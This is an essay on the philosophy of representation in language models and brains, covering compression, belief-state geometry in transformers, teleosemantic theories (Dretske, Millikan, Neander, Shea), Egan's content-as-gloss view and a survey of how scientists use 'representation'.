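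Training a model to predict the next word also trains it to compress text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p. If a model assigns "lamb" a probability of ½ after "Mary had a little", the code needs 1 bit for that word. If the model assigns it a probability of one in a thousand, the code needs about 10 bits. Training reduces the average of these code lengths, though they may be measured in a unit other than bits. A model that predicts a text better can therefore be used to store it in fewer bits, and the best possible predictor of some data is also the best possible compressor of it, as Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models*.

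This calculation leaves out the size of the model. A network large enough to memorise its training text could encode that text in very few bits without having found any regularity in it. It could not do the same for text it has never seen, so short encodings of new text are much better evidence that the network has learned general patterns.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the factorisation account from Word2Vec to next-word prediction, using a simplified model that learns a vector for each word and each context. Concepts again emerge as the main components of the training data's statistics. But the simplified model does not explain how a network computes the vector for a context that was not in its training data.

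### Belief states

Some of the clearest evidence on what activations encode comes from artificial data whose source the researchers know completely. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from sources with hidden states. They explain the theory with a source that repeats a three-step cycle: a 0, then a 1, then a digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone who doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence began has to work out the current position from the digits.

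If the reader has seen "01", only one position in the sequence is possible, so the next digit must be the random one and the digit after it must be 0. If the reader has instead seen "10", either the 1 was fixed and the 0 random, or the reverse. These possibilities are equally likely, so the next digit is equally likely to be a fixed 0 or a fixed 1. The best prediction for the next digit is therefore fifty-fifty in both cases, but the probability that the digit after that is 0 is 1 after "01" and only ¼ after "10".

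The reader's probabilities for the possible positions are called a belief state, though the term implies nothing about belief in the ordinary sense. Each new digit changes them by a fixed rule. If η is the list of probabilities before a symbol x arrives, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of producing x while moving from each hidden state to each other one, the new list is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1),

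where 1 is a column of ones and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The best possible predictor must distinguish histories that have different implications for the future, even when they have the same implications for the next symbol.

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained transformers do this. One of their sources, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64-number activations to the correct points, and the fractal appeared in the map's output, becoming sharper as training went on. When they shuffled which activation went with which point, the fitted map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

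Another source produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the network's encodings closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and matched the distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). If the network encoded only its next prediction, belief states that give the same prediction should have had the same encoding. The researchers had to combine the activations from all the layers, because the last layer can predict the next digit without keeping distinctions that don't affect it.

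A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), found that in networks trained on Mess3, the fractal present after the attention step differs from the one the belief states form. The correct geometry appears only in the final layer. Attention adds up contributions from earlier symbols, with weights that shrink with distance, and this restricts how it can update a belief.

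These results bear on both sides of the dispute. The networks received only sequences of symbols, never the hidden states, and they learned exactly what efficient prediction of those sequences requires. That fits the view that activations are statistical encodings. But the encodings are organised by the state of the source that produces the symbols. As with any probe, the result does not establish that later layers use the belief states.

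### What the view explains, and who holds it

A defender of the encoding view can accept all of these findings. A word vector records which words a word occurs with, and an activation records what a whole passage implies about the words that follow. The activation's record is far more elaborate, but Wu's point that complexity does not distinguish the kinds still applies.

The defender can also point to how much encodings explain without reference to what any state is about. A network treats two words as similar because they occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. Analogies work because attributes contribute additively to PMI. What a network learns from one task transfers to others because many tasks depend on the same regularities. For instance, a model trained to predict the next word can do some translation because its training text contains phrases followed by their translations.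 Fluent text comes from repeating a single step, in which the model gives a probability to each possible next word and the program picks one and adds it to the text.

Another attraction of the account is that it doesn't assume any prior understanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that anyone who calls a brain state a "message" takes out a "loan of intelligence", because a message needs something that can read it. In *Debt-free intelligence*, Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues consider whether autoencoders avoid this loan. An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input through a middle layer with fewer numbers than the input has, and it can succeed only by extracting regularities. Shannon's theory of communication requires the sender and receiver to agree beforehand on a list of possible messages. Davies-Barton and colleagues think an autoencoder is better described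 as needing no such list than as building its own, because it becomes attuned to structure already in its input.

Their argument only partly supports the encoding view. They follow the psychologist James Gibson, who took information to be structure in the light and sound that reach an animal. An autoencoder or a brain attuned to that kind of structure would have access to the animal's surroundings, whereas defenders of the encoding view hold that a language model has access only to text.

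Yetman identifies several writers who take a deflationary view of language models. In 2021, Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the models only reproduce patterns in their input. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG" of the text on the web. Yetman takes some of these remarks to mean that the models work like look-up tables, which match stored inputs to stored outputs.

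The claim that networks only memorise their training text is stronger than the encoding view requires, and less plausible. Even Word2Vec stores a few hundred numbers per word rather than the sentences it was trained on. From these numbers it can estimate how well two words go together, even if they never appeared together in the text. A defender of the encoding view can therefore accept that networks generalise widely, and claim only that they do so by following statistical patterns.

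Wu does not commit to this view, although the paper is easy to mistake for a defence of it. Wu describes language models as a diagnostic case and expressly declines to prove that they lack content-manipulable representations. Wu finds the published tests "broadly consistent" with states that follow statistics instead of content, but the tests cited date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable than the ones tested. Wu concludes more firmly that fluent language doesn't settle the matter, which is compatible with some states inside a language model having content.

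### Yetman's reply about compression

Chiang's comparison suggests an objection to the claim that language models represent anything. A JPEG file stores a photograph in less space by discarding detail, and nobody thinks the file understands the picture. If a language model is likewise only a compressed copy of its training text, its apparent grasp of a subject might be a side effect of the compression.

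Yetman accepts the comparison between networks and compressors but rejects the conclusion that networks don't represent things. On Yetman's account, compression may be how a network forms representations. Many theories of cognition hold that brains also reduce sensory input to a smaller set of states useful for prediction. Calling a network a compressor therefore doesn't rule out that it represents things.

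The three-step source shows how compression could have this effect. Half the digits are 0 and half are 1, so a program that uses only the frequency of each digit needs 1 bit per digit. A program that tracks the position in the cycle needs a bit only for the random digit, which averages a third of a bit per digit. For 300 digits, the encoded length falls from 300 bits to about 100. Pressure to compress therefore favours a state that tracks the hidden position.

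But compression doesn't always do this. A JPEG encoder stores the patterns of brightness and colour in a photograph of a rainy street, as it would for any other photograph, and nothing it does depends on the presence of rain. Whether compression produces states that follow the causes of the data depends on the data, the available methods and how far the compression goes. Yetman's reply therefore shows that compression doesn't rule out representation, but it doesn't establish that the states of any particular network have content.

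It also matters what Yetman means by a representation. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

- The state carries mutual information about the feature.
- The system is able to exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature.
- The state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

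Yetman claims that the four conditions together are sufficient for representation, not that each is necessary. They do not require that the state could be wrong, and the feature may belong to the text itself. A state that registers that a passage is in French, and so causes the model to continue in French, would qualify. Someone who holds that language models have only statistical encodings of text could agree that such states exist, and even call them representations, while denying that any of them is about the weather. Yetman's conclusion directly contradicts the encoding view only if that view includes the claim that networks rely on memorised associations.

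### Can a state follow both statistics and content?

The encoding view holds that a network's states are only statistical encodings, and showing that they are statistical encodings is not enough to establish this. The usual argument is that the states track the distribution of words and therefore do not track what the words are about, which assumes that a state cannot track both.

An experiment by Karkada and colleagues on the names of the months makes the assumption doubtful. They took a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, removed every entry that recorded two months occurring together, and computed vectors of 1,000 numbers from what was left. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which is also a verb). The information had to come from other words. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs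 more with "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The vector for "July" is therefore where it is largely because the time of year affects what people do and write about. Season is a common cause of thousands of word counts, and a vector that fits those counts will vary with season. In this case, tracking the distribution is a way of tracking something outside the text. The same is true of an ideal predictor of the three-step source. It distinguishes two histories if and only if they have different implications for future digits, which for this source means different implications for the position in the cycle.

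The example of the months shows that following the statistics is not by itself a reason to deny that a state has content, because a state with content would often follow them too. The example leaves open whether the vector for "July" has a season as its content, since a state can vary with something without standing for it, as a puddle varies with rain.

Defenders of the view also need to specify which statistics they mean. If they mean how often pairs of words occur together, the view is true of Word2Vec but false of transformers. The transformer learned the structure of the source whose third digit depends on whether the first two match, even though no two digits in that source are correlated. If they mean the full set of probabilities for what comes next in every possible context, the view risks becoming trivial. Those probabilities cover the sentence about rain that stopped a week ago,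 so a model that handles the sentence correctly is following them, and no success at writing could count against the view. Yetman finds a similar ambiguity in the remark about stitching linguistic forms together, which could be an uncontroversial description of the task or a substantial claim about how the models perform it.

The view has substance when read as a claim about what a model does when the usual patterns of its training text and the facts of a case support different predictions. Suppose a model reads a story set in an invented country where July is the coldest month. If the model's state for "July" affects later words only through the words that usually appear near "July", it should still make "beach" more likely than "sledge". If the state has come to stand for the coldest month, it should make "sledge" more likely. Many mixtures of the two are possible, and the answer may differ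 between states within the same network.

The argument from exchanging "rain" and "sun" is limited for a similar reason. It shows that a vector's position does not determine what the vector is about, but not that a state with such a position is about nothing. The commuter's brain state also has a position among other brain states, and a scientist who knew only the relations among those states could not work out that it was about rain. The state is connected with rain through how it arises and what it leads the commuter to do. Suppose an engineer connected the word vectors to a microphone and a motor, so that when someone nearby mentioned rain, the vector at +1 caused the motor to close a skylight. The vector would keep its position among the others, but its effects would now depend partly on the weather and would help determine whether the floor got wet.

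## The view that function and use make a state a representation

Suppose the skylight's microphone picks up the word "train" and the network processes it as "rain". The vector at +1 occurs, the motor runs and the skylight closes under a clear sky. Most people would call this a mistake, but the wiring alone doesn't make it one, because the motor did what the vector always makes it do. It is a mistake only if the vector was supposed to occur with rain, not just with sounds like "rain".

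Many philosophers think that functions can explain this "supposed to". A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it. Hearts have always thumped too, but thumping isn't their function, because the noise didn't help. Similarly, a state whose function is to indicate rain can fail by occurring when there is no rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the standards that functions set are meant to be descriptive. Saying what a heart is for reports a fact about its history and doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do. Philosophers call theories that base content on functions teleosemantic.

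### How learning recruits a state

Dretske's version, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), concerns learning. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates it with an animal that learns to reach to the right for a peanut when a light comes on. Error enters in five steps:

1. The animal has an internal state that occurs when the light is on. There is a peanut on the right whenever the light is on, so the state also indicates a peanut.
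2. The animal happens to reach to the right while it is in this state, and gets the peanut.
3. The reward strengthens the link between the state and the reaching.
4. The link now exists because the state indicated a peanut. Learning has recruited the state, and the state has acquired the function of indicating a peanut on the right.
5. One day the light comes on and there is no peanut. The state occurs anyway and the animal reaches. The state has failed to perform its function, so it misrepresents.

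Dretske calls the light the triggering cause of the reach. The earlier connection between the state and peanuts is a structuring cause, which explains why the light now makes the animal reach to the right instead of doing something else.

But the state indicated the light as well as the peanut, so it is unclear why its function concerns the peanut. Dretske had already faced this difficulty in 1986 with bacteria that steer by an internal magnet. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The internal magnet has made an error if its function is to indicate water low in oxygen, but it has worked perfectly if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

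Dretske responded by reserving determinate content for creatures that can keep learning new signs of the same thing. If the animal could also learn to expect a peanut from a bell or a smell, no fixed list of signs could serve as a rival content. Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so each animal ends up with a finite list. Dretske later dropped the requirement as a condition on having content at all, but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

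Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, presents the problem as a dilemma. If a state must indicate its content perfectly during learning, an animal can make mistakes only after it leaves the environment it learned in, but real animals make mistakes throughout learning. If a looser correlation is enough, a state that controls a bird's pecking will correlate to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks. Each of these also correlates with reward to some degree, so reward alone doesn't determine which one the state represents.

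### Consumers and producers

Millikan looks instead at how the state is used after it occurs. On her theory, the state's content is the condition that had to hold for its consumer, the system that uses the state, to act successfully in the way that explains why natural selection preserved such consumers.

Millikan's best-known example is the dance a honeybee uses to direct others to nectar. Suppose, as Shea does, that two seconds of waggling straight up sends the other bees 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, flights of this kind helped the hive when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance means that there is nectar there. The bees only need to fly where the dance sends them, and they can do that without understanding it.

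The signal doesn't need to be reliable either. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. Suppose staying on the surface near a predator is 100 times as harmful to a beaver as the feeding it loses by diving. If diving always works, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 100, so beavers could do well by diving even if 95 slaps in 100 were false alarms. The slap would still mean danger, because diving helped only when there was danger. A rule that took the slap to mean its most probable cause would give the wrong answer.

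Karen Neander bases a state's content on the system that produces it. The state represents what that system was selected for responding to, where responding to something means being caused by it to do something else. Neander calls this kind of function a response function. An object, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all cause a visual state. But the visual system responds to the light and the retinal image as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Neander uses this asymmetry to exclude them from the content.

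### The frog and the pellet

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are usually insects. Suppose an experimenter flicks a small dark pellet past a frog, and the frog snaps at it. The frog's visual state caused the snap, but philosophers disagree about whether that state was wrong.

Millikan holds that the state means there is frog food, because snapping helped earlier frogs only when it fed them. On her view, the frog is therefore wrong about the pellet. Neander holds that the state represents something small, dark and moving. A frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured it for doing so. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so on Neander's view the state is correct even though the pellet isn't food.

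Neander's account still leaves room for error. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. The three accounts compare as follows:

| Account | What the state represents | Snap at a pellet | Damaged frog's snap at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Unsettled between food and a small, dark, moving thing | Unsettled | Error |
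| Millikan | Frog food | Error | Error |
| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | No error | Error |

Paul Pietroski invented a case that separates Millikan's account from Neander's more sharply. The kimu are colour-blind animals, but a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state and climb a hill every morning to see something red. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in the direction of the red thing, and she accepts this result. Pietroski finds it implausible, because the kimu would run happily towards a red flag planted among the snorf and might not recognise a snorf if they saw one.

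Neander's theory gives the content "red", which is more useful for predicting where a kimu will run. It also suits vision science, which generally holds that the brain works out an object's visible features before anything invisible about it. But "red" alone doesn't explain why climbing the hill kept the kimu alive. The explanation also needs the fact that red things were usually away from the snorf. There is therefore a reason to prefer Millikan's content when explaining success and failure, and Neander's when explaining how an eye and brain sort their inputs.

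### Shea's theory: the task

Shea thinks Millikan's account works well for signals between animals but is hard to apply inside a brain. Brain areas send signals forwards, backwards and sideways, and there is often no separate part that takes in representations and produces behaviour. Learning causes a further problem. People can learn a loon's song using a general ability to pick up patterns in sound, but the evolutionary function of that ability doesn't settle whether the state they acquire should track loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound.

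Shea therefore leaves out consumers and asks what the whole system achieves and how its internal states enable it to do so. An outcome the system achieves is its task function only if the system produces it robustly and some process has stabilised it.

An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder may lose its balance on a branch, recover, get past a guard on the pole and still reach the nuts. A ball that shakes constantly will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this outcome isn't robust, because the ball shakes in the same way whatever its inputs.

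Three processes can stabilise an outcome:

- Natural selection. Bees find nectar partly because earlier hives that found it left more descendants.
- Learning from feedback. A child claps because clapping has made a parent smile.
- The persistence of an individual organism. A bacterium that turns away from a harmful chemical survives to do so again.

A task function can reduce an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. A rat acquires such a function when it learns to press a lever to stimulate its own brain. Deliberate design can also give a system a task function without stabilisation, so a robot built to find a power source and blow itself up would have one.

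### Shea's theory: the relation to the world

A system performs its task by exploiting relations between its internal states and its surroundings. The simpler kind is correlation. As in Shea's 2007 account of information, a single reason must explain the correlation throughout some region, but the state may now either raise or lower the probability of the condition it correlates with. In Shea's example, a shade of green marks dangerous bacteria on meat. Someone who fell ill after eating green meat might also avoid leaves of that colour. If the leaves happened to be poisonous for an unrelated reason, the person would be right to avoid them only by accident, because the correlation in meat doesn't extend to plants. The other kind is structural correspondence, as when relations among cells in a rat's brain mirror relations among places.

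A state has many exploitable correlations, so Shea needs a way to choose among them. On his theory, a state gets its content from the correlations that explain how the system performs its task without relying on a further correlation. Shea calls this unmediated explanatory information. The frog's state correlates with small black things, but this explains how frogs get fed only if one adds that such things are often food. Its correlation with nutritious flying objects explains this without the addition. On Shea's theory, as on Millikan's, the frog is therefore wrong about the pellet.

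Shea's main illustration is a simple cart that moves along a line. Suppose there is a charger at position 10. One internal state, r, varies with the cart's position, and another, t, sets a target. The cart subtracts one from the other,

δ = t − r,

and the result controls its motion, so that it stops when δ is zero. At first t changes at random from time to time. When the cart happens to stop at the charger, the charge fixes t at 10. Learning has now made reaching the charger a task function.

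If the cart starts at 4, δ is 6 and the cart moves forward until it stops at 10. If someone pushes it back to 2, δ becomes 8 and the cart returns to 10. It succeeds because r represents the cart's position, t the charger's location and δ the distance between them. If a lamp makes one end of the line brighter, r also correlates with brightness. But that correlation explains the cart's success only because brightness varies with position, so r represents position.

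Suppose a fault adds 3 to r. At position x, the cart computes δ = 10 − (x + 3) = 7 − x, so it stops at 7 and eventually runs out of power. It stops there because r represents it as being at 10. In Shea's theory, misrepresentation explains failures like this one, and correct representation explains success.

### Swampman

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson (1987), lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. Swampman would talk and act like Davidson, but he has no history of selection or learning. Teleosemantic theories therefore imply that his states have no functions and no content, which many people find very hard to believe.

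One response is that intuitions about Swampman are unreliable. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old car, except that its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. The gauge isn't broken, because it never had the function of measuring fuel, even though we may be tempted to call it broken. Millikan and Neander compare content to water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water, even if everyone called it that. If content depends on history in the way that being water depends on chemical composition, Swampman's states only resemble states with content.

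Shea accepts that Swampman has no content at first, but argues that there is also nothing yet for content to explain. Suppose lightning has just created two monkeys. One grasps any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. Neither has a history yet that would make its reaching a success or a failure. A few days later, grasping grapes has fed the first monkey and strengthened its habit, while reaching to the side has neither fed the second monkey nor strengthened its habit. The first monkey now has a task function and states with content. Shea notes that on standard teleosemantic theories, a creature without evolutionary ancestors would have no content even after a long life.

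This answer is an improvement because it requires only a recent history, which any creature that learns will soon have. It also means that a theory based on function need not exclude artificial systems, as Landau and Keren (2026) observe in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training language models already counts as the right kind of selection. A harder version of the objection concerns consciousness. If Swampman's brain gave him an experience of red, it would presumably seem to him that something was red, which already looks like content. Shea deliberately leaves conscious states out of the theory.

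### Yetman's map of Toronto

Yetman's four conditions (information, exploitability, robust behaviour and a causal part in producing it) require no history. He explains them with a paper map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and its owner can exploit that information by turning where the map shows a turning. Using the map to soak up spilled milk would not exploit the information, because the paper would absorb the milk whatever streets it showed.

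The map also carries information about which ink was available at the factory and how modern maps are usually formatted. The owner does nothing that depends on either fact, so the map doesn't represent them. Yetman allows that it could in other circumstances. If a historian dated maps by their ink, for example, the ink would guide behaviour related to when and where a map was printed.

Yetman rejects Shea's link between representation and success. Someone who consistently lines up a map's compass the wrong way round will get lost every time, but it would be odd to deny that this person has a map. And a map that is right about the highways but wrong about everything else will serve a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect map would. How well a representation works depends on how the system uses it, so Yetman requires only that the behaviour be robust, even if it robustly fails.

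These examples count against any simple rule that accurate maps bring success and inaccurate ones bring failure. They are less damaging to Shea's theory, because paper maps, unlike brain states, get their content from the people who drew them. A paper map keeps that content however badly someone reads it.

State A used to occur when a cup was on the left. With the prism glasses on, it occurs when the cup is on the right, and it robustly guides the person's reaching to the wrong side. A seems to meet all four of Yetman's conditions, but they don't settle whether it now means "left" or "right", because it carries the same amount of information about both. On Shea's theory, A means "left" and is wrong while the glasses are on, because successful reaches to the left stabilised the link between A and reaching left. A state can therefore keep representing while the system fails, but some past success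 may be needed to fix which of two opposite contents it has.

### How precise does content have to be?

Functions don't always narrow content down to one candidate. In Neander's example, a gene alters an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen. This lets the antelope reach higher ground, eat better grass and have more young. Each of these effects helped the gene spread, so each could count as its function. The frog's visual state has a similar chain of effects, since frogs got food by detecting small, dark, moving things. Nicholas Agar suggests combining the two candidates, so that the state represents small, dark, moving food.

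Millikan's account can also make content too specific. Snapping helped a frog only if the fly carried no disease and no crow was standing nearby, and the frog also needed gravity and oxygen. Millikan can exclude gravity and oxygen because they are always present and don't vary with the frog's state. This reply works less clearly for diseases and crows, which come and go. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that no proposed solution to the frog problem is convincing.

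Shea accepts some indeterminacy in what a state represents. The cart's state t might represent the location of a charger or the location of something worth reaching. Nothing the cart encounters separates the two, so there is no reason to expect its state to do so. This indeterminacy is reasonable for carts and perhaps for frogs, but it would be a serious problem for people, who can easily think about food without thinking about small dark specks.

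Buckner's forward-looking theory treats more flexible animals differently. It holds that a state's content is whatever the animal's learning tends to make the state track better over time, as the animal detects and corrects its own failed predictions. Suppose a bird pecks at a dark speck, finds that it is grit and becomes better at telling prey from grit. On this theory, the bird's state represents prey, even while the bird still sometimes responds to grit. A frog that could never make such corrections would give us no similar reason to say that its state represents food rather than specks.

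Shea objects to theories that base functions on future effects, because a future effect cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now, and because almost any behaviour might turn out to help in some circumstances. Buckner's theory is less open to these objections than most, since the animal can already detect its errors, and this ability limits which future changes count.

### Whether history matters to a working system

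Critics also doubt that history can matter to what a system is doing now. Imagine two carts with identical parts. The red cart learned to stop at 10, where its charger is. The blue cart learned to stop at 7, where its charger is, but a power surge has since reset its t to 10. The carts are now physically alike, and both will drive to 10. On Shea's theory, only the blue cart's t misrepresents the location of its charger. An engineer who wants to predict where either cart will go next can ignore this difference.

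The engineer doesn't need history to explain why the blue cart runs out of power either, because the charger is at 7 and the cart stops at 10. But these present facts don't explain why carts of this type usually stop at their chargers when they could have stopped anywhere. Learning explains that, and it also makes the blue cart's stopping place a failure. History therefore helps explain why a system's machinery fits its surroundings, but it isn't needed to explain each step of the processing.

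### Ramsey's complaint

The philosopher William Ramsey worries that "use" can be defined so weakly that every cause counts as a representation. He complained in 2017 that the representational theory of mind was turning into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Yetman thinks this describes machine learning well, since researchers there apply the word "representation" to essentially anything that lies causally between a network's input and its output.

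Landau and Keren consider this harmless in engineering, but not when researchers draw larger conclusions from it. Their example is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which reported that as models grow, their activations arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar ways, and explained this as the models converging on one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that a similar arrangement doesn't establish what any state is about, or what it does in the model. They also cite later work in which much of the similarity disappeared once the researchers corrected for model size.

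Ramsey (2007) uses the firing pin of a rifle as a test case. When the trigger moves, the pin moves and causes the shot, as it was designed to do. Saying that the pin represents the trigger's movement adds nothing to the description of one part pushing the next.

The firing pin is a problem for Yetman because it seems to meet all four of the conditions he offers as sufficient for representation. It carries information about the trigger, the shot depends on it, and a good rifle fires when someone pulls the trigger, in warm weather or cold. Shea's definition of robustness excludes the firing pin, because the rifle responds to only one kind of input. Shea also excludes the magnetic bacterium, arguing that a simple causal chain from the magnetic field to the direction of swimming explains its behaviour equally well. A supporter of Yetman's conditions could adopt Shea's stricter notion of robustness,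 which would answer Ramsey without bringing in history.

### What content explains

Correlation explains why a behaviour could work, as when a warden goes out on smoky days. Statistical encoding explains why a system treats similar inputs alike. But neither specifies what outcome the behaviour is for, so neither distinguishes success from failure.

Content also gives a simpler explanation of behaviour that reaches one outcome in many ways. The squirrel's muscles move differently on each trip to the feeder. A purely physical account would have to explain each trip separately, and would leave out that they all end at the nuts. An explanation that mentions the squirrel's representations of the feeder and of its own position covers every trip.

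Shea adds that content predicts how errors spread. An error at one stage of processing causes errors in later stages that depend on it, but not in earlier or separate ones. For example, the cart will stop at 7 if a fault either adds 3 to r or subtracts 3 from t, so we can't tell from where it stops which state is wrong. But suppose the line ends in a drop at 20, and the cart also uses r to brake before it gets there. If someone pushes the cart towards the drop, it will brake three units too early if r is wrong, but in the right place if t is wrong.

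## Doubts about content as a further level

An engineer can explain everything Shea's cart does without saying that r represents the cart's position. The subtraction accounts for where the cart stops, both when r matches its position and when a fault adds 3 to r. Saying that r represents the position, and misrepresents it after the fault, seems to add nothing to this explanation.

### Egan's argument that content is a gloss

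The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that talk of content helps people understand such explanations but isn't part of them. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) sets out Egan's argument to answer it.

Egan separates the "theory proper", which provides the explanation, from a "gloss" that connects it with what readers already care about. The theory proper of a part of the brain specifies the mathematical function that the part computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and the external things that the part's states normally covary with. Egan holds that this is enough to explain why the system succeeds at its task and why it occasionally fails.

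A neuroscientist who finds cells that respond to faces will probably say that the cells represent faces. But the cells' activity also covaries with face-like shapes, and with two dots above a curved line. In Egan's view, the scientist picks "face" from these candidates because readers want to know how people recognise faces.

Egan sets two conditions for content to belong to the theory proper, and she thinks it meets neither. First, scientists would have to classify states partly by their content, so that a change in content would be a change in the system itself. Second, a natural relation, rather than the scientist's convenience, would have to fix the content. David Marr's theory of vision, for example, includes a mechanism that detects edges by computing a function that sharpens gradual changes in brightness. The mechanism would compute the same function in surroundings where something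 else caused those changes, so its content could change while it worked exactly as before. The long dispute over the frog also gives some reason to doubt that a natural relation fixes content.

### Heemskerk's reply from face cells

Heemskerk accepts both conditions and argues that an experiment on macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, published in 2017, meets them. Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on 200 images of faces, then reduced each face to 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for what they called appearance, such as the colour and texture of the skin. A face cell's response was close to a dot product, which is the sum of the 50 numbers after each is multiplied by a weight specific to that cell.

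Suppose each face is described by only two numbers, and one face scores 2 for shape and 5 for appearance. A cell with weights (1, 0) gives 2, and a cell with weights (0, 1) gives 5. Both cells carry out the same kind of calculation, but one encodes shape and the other appearance. Chang and Tsao found mostly shape cells in one region of the monkeys' brains and mostly appearance cells in another, and they said the regions differ in what their cells encode, not in how they encode it. Location can't distinguish the two types either, because each region contained some cells of both.

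A defender of Egan might reply that cells with different weights compute different functions, so the mathematics does distinguish them. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights. They depend on which features of a face each cell responds to, and unless someone specifies that the first number measures shape, the weights don't help explain how a monkey recognises a face.

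For the second condition, Heemskerk relies on limits within the brain. Earlier cells must be able to detect a feature, and later cells must be able to extract it. For example, a neuron might fire 50 times a second for green and 100 for blue, but connect to later neurons that treat every rate above 50 as 50. A scientist could read the colour from this neuron but the animal couldn't, so the difference between green and blue is not part of what the neuron represents for the animal. Heemskerk concedes that "face" is a gloss in Chang and Tsao's paper, because the cells encode precise arrangements of landmarks and the paper never gives "face" a technical definition. Heemskerk also grants that further tests are needed to establish whether the monkey's brain decodes the cells as Chang and Tsao did when they reconstructed faces from about 200 of them.

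This is a good answer to the charge that scientists choose contents freely. It is less effective against the claim that content explains nothing. Facts about which facial features drive which cells are facts about covariation, and Egan already includes such facts in the theory proper. The limits on encoding and decoding also don't determine when a cell misrepresents something.

Egan's position is weaker in its reliance on the word "normally". After the fault, r covaries perfectly well with the cart's position plus 3. The engineer can call this a failure only by treating the earlier relation as the standard and the charger as the place where the cart ought to stop. On Shea's theory, the cart's history of learning supplies both standards. Anyone who accepts that history as part of the explanation has accepted most of what Shea means by content, and their remaining disagreement with Egan is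 largely about the word "content". Those who think the engineer simply picks the standard should side with Egan.

### Pluralism

A critic could accept that some states have content and still deny that content is what "representation" really means. Baker and colleagues think their levels support different research projects, and they don't expect one definition to suit every project.

They give the example of a network trained only to categorise images. A simple decoder can recover an object's pose from the middle layers, but not from the input or the output. Researchers could give different answers about where the network represents pose without disagreeing, because they are asking different questions. Someone interested in information alone could say that the pixels represent it, since later processing can't add information. Someone interested in what is easy to extract would name the middle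 layers. Someone who wants to explain how the network categorises objects would have to find out whether anything uses the pose information, and it might be that nothing does.

This kind of pluralism is compatible with the idea that some states have content. Wu says that the three marks aren't a universal definition of representation and that weaker notions have legitimate uses. But pluralism works only if researchers know which notion they are using, and there is some evidence that many don't.

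### Favela and Machery's survey

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers apply the word "representation" instead of asking them to define it. They emailed 14,338 invitations, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. The survey was completed by 736 people. After exclusions, they analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

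Each participant read about four experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, such as faces and houses. They then rated six descriptions of the response on a seven-point scale. Three described it as representing the stimulus, being about it or identifying it. The other three described it as carrying information about the stimulus, responding to it or processing it. Participants read different versions of one detail in three of the experiments.

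| What participants read | Effect on how they used "represents" |
|---|---|
| The response came from one neuron, or from a whole brain area | Almost none |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces; no significant effect among neuroscientists |
| The area merely correlated with faces, or also fed into a larger network | None found |
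| An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject "misrepresents" |

A very large majority of respondents answered yes when asked whether cognition involves representations. Yet when the scientists rated the claim that a brain area "represents" a face, their average was close to "neither agree nor disagree", although they readily agreed that the area responded to the face, processed it or carried information about it. Ratings for "represents" clustered around the middle, so the average was not the result of strong agreement and strong disagreement cancelling out.

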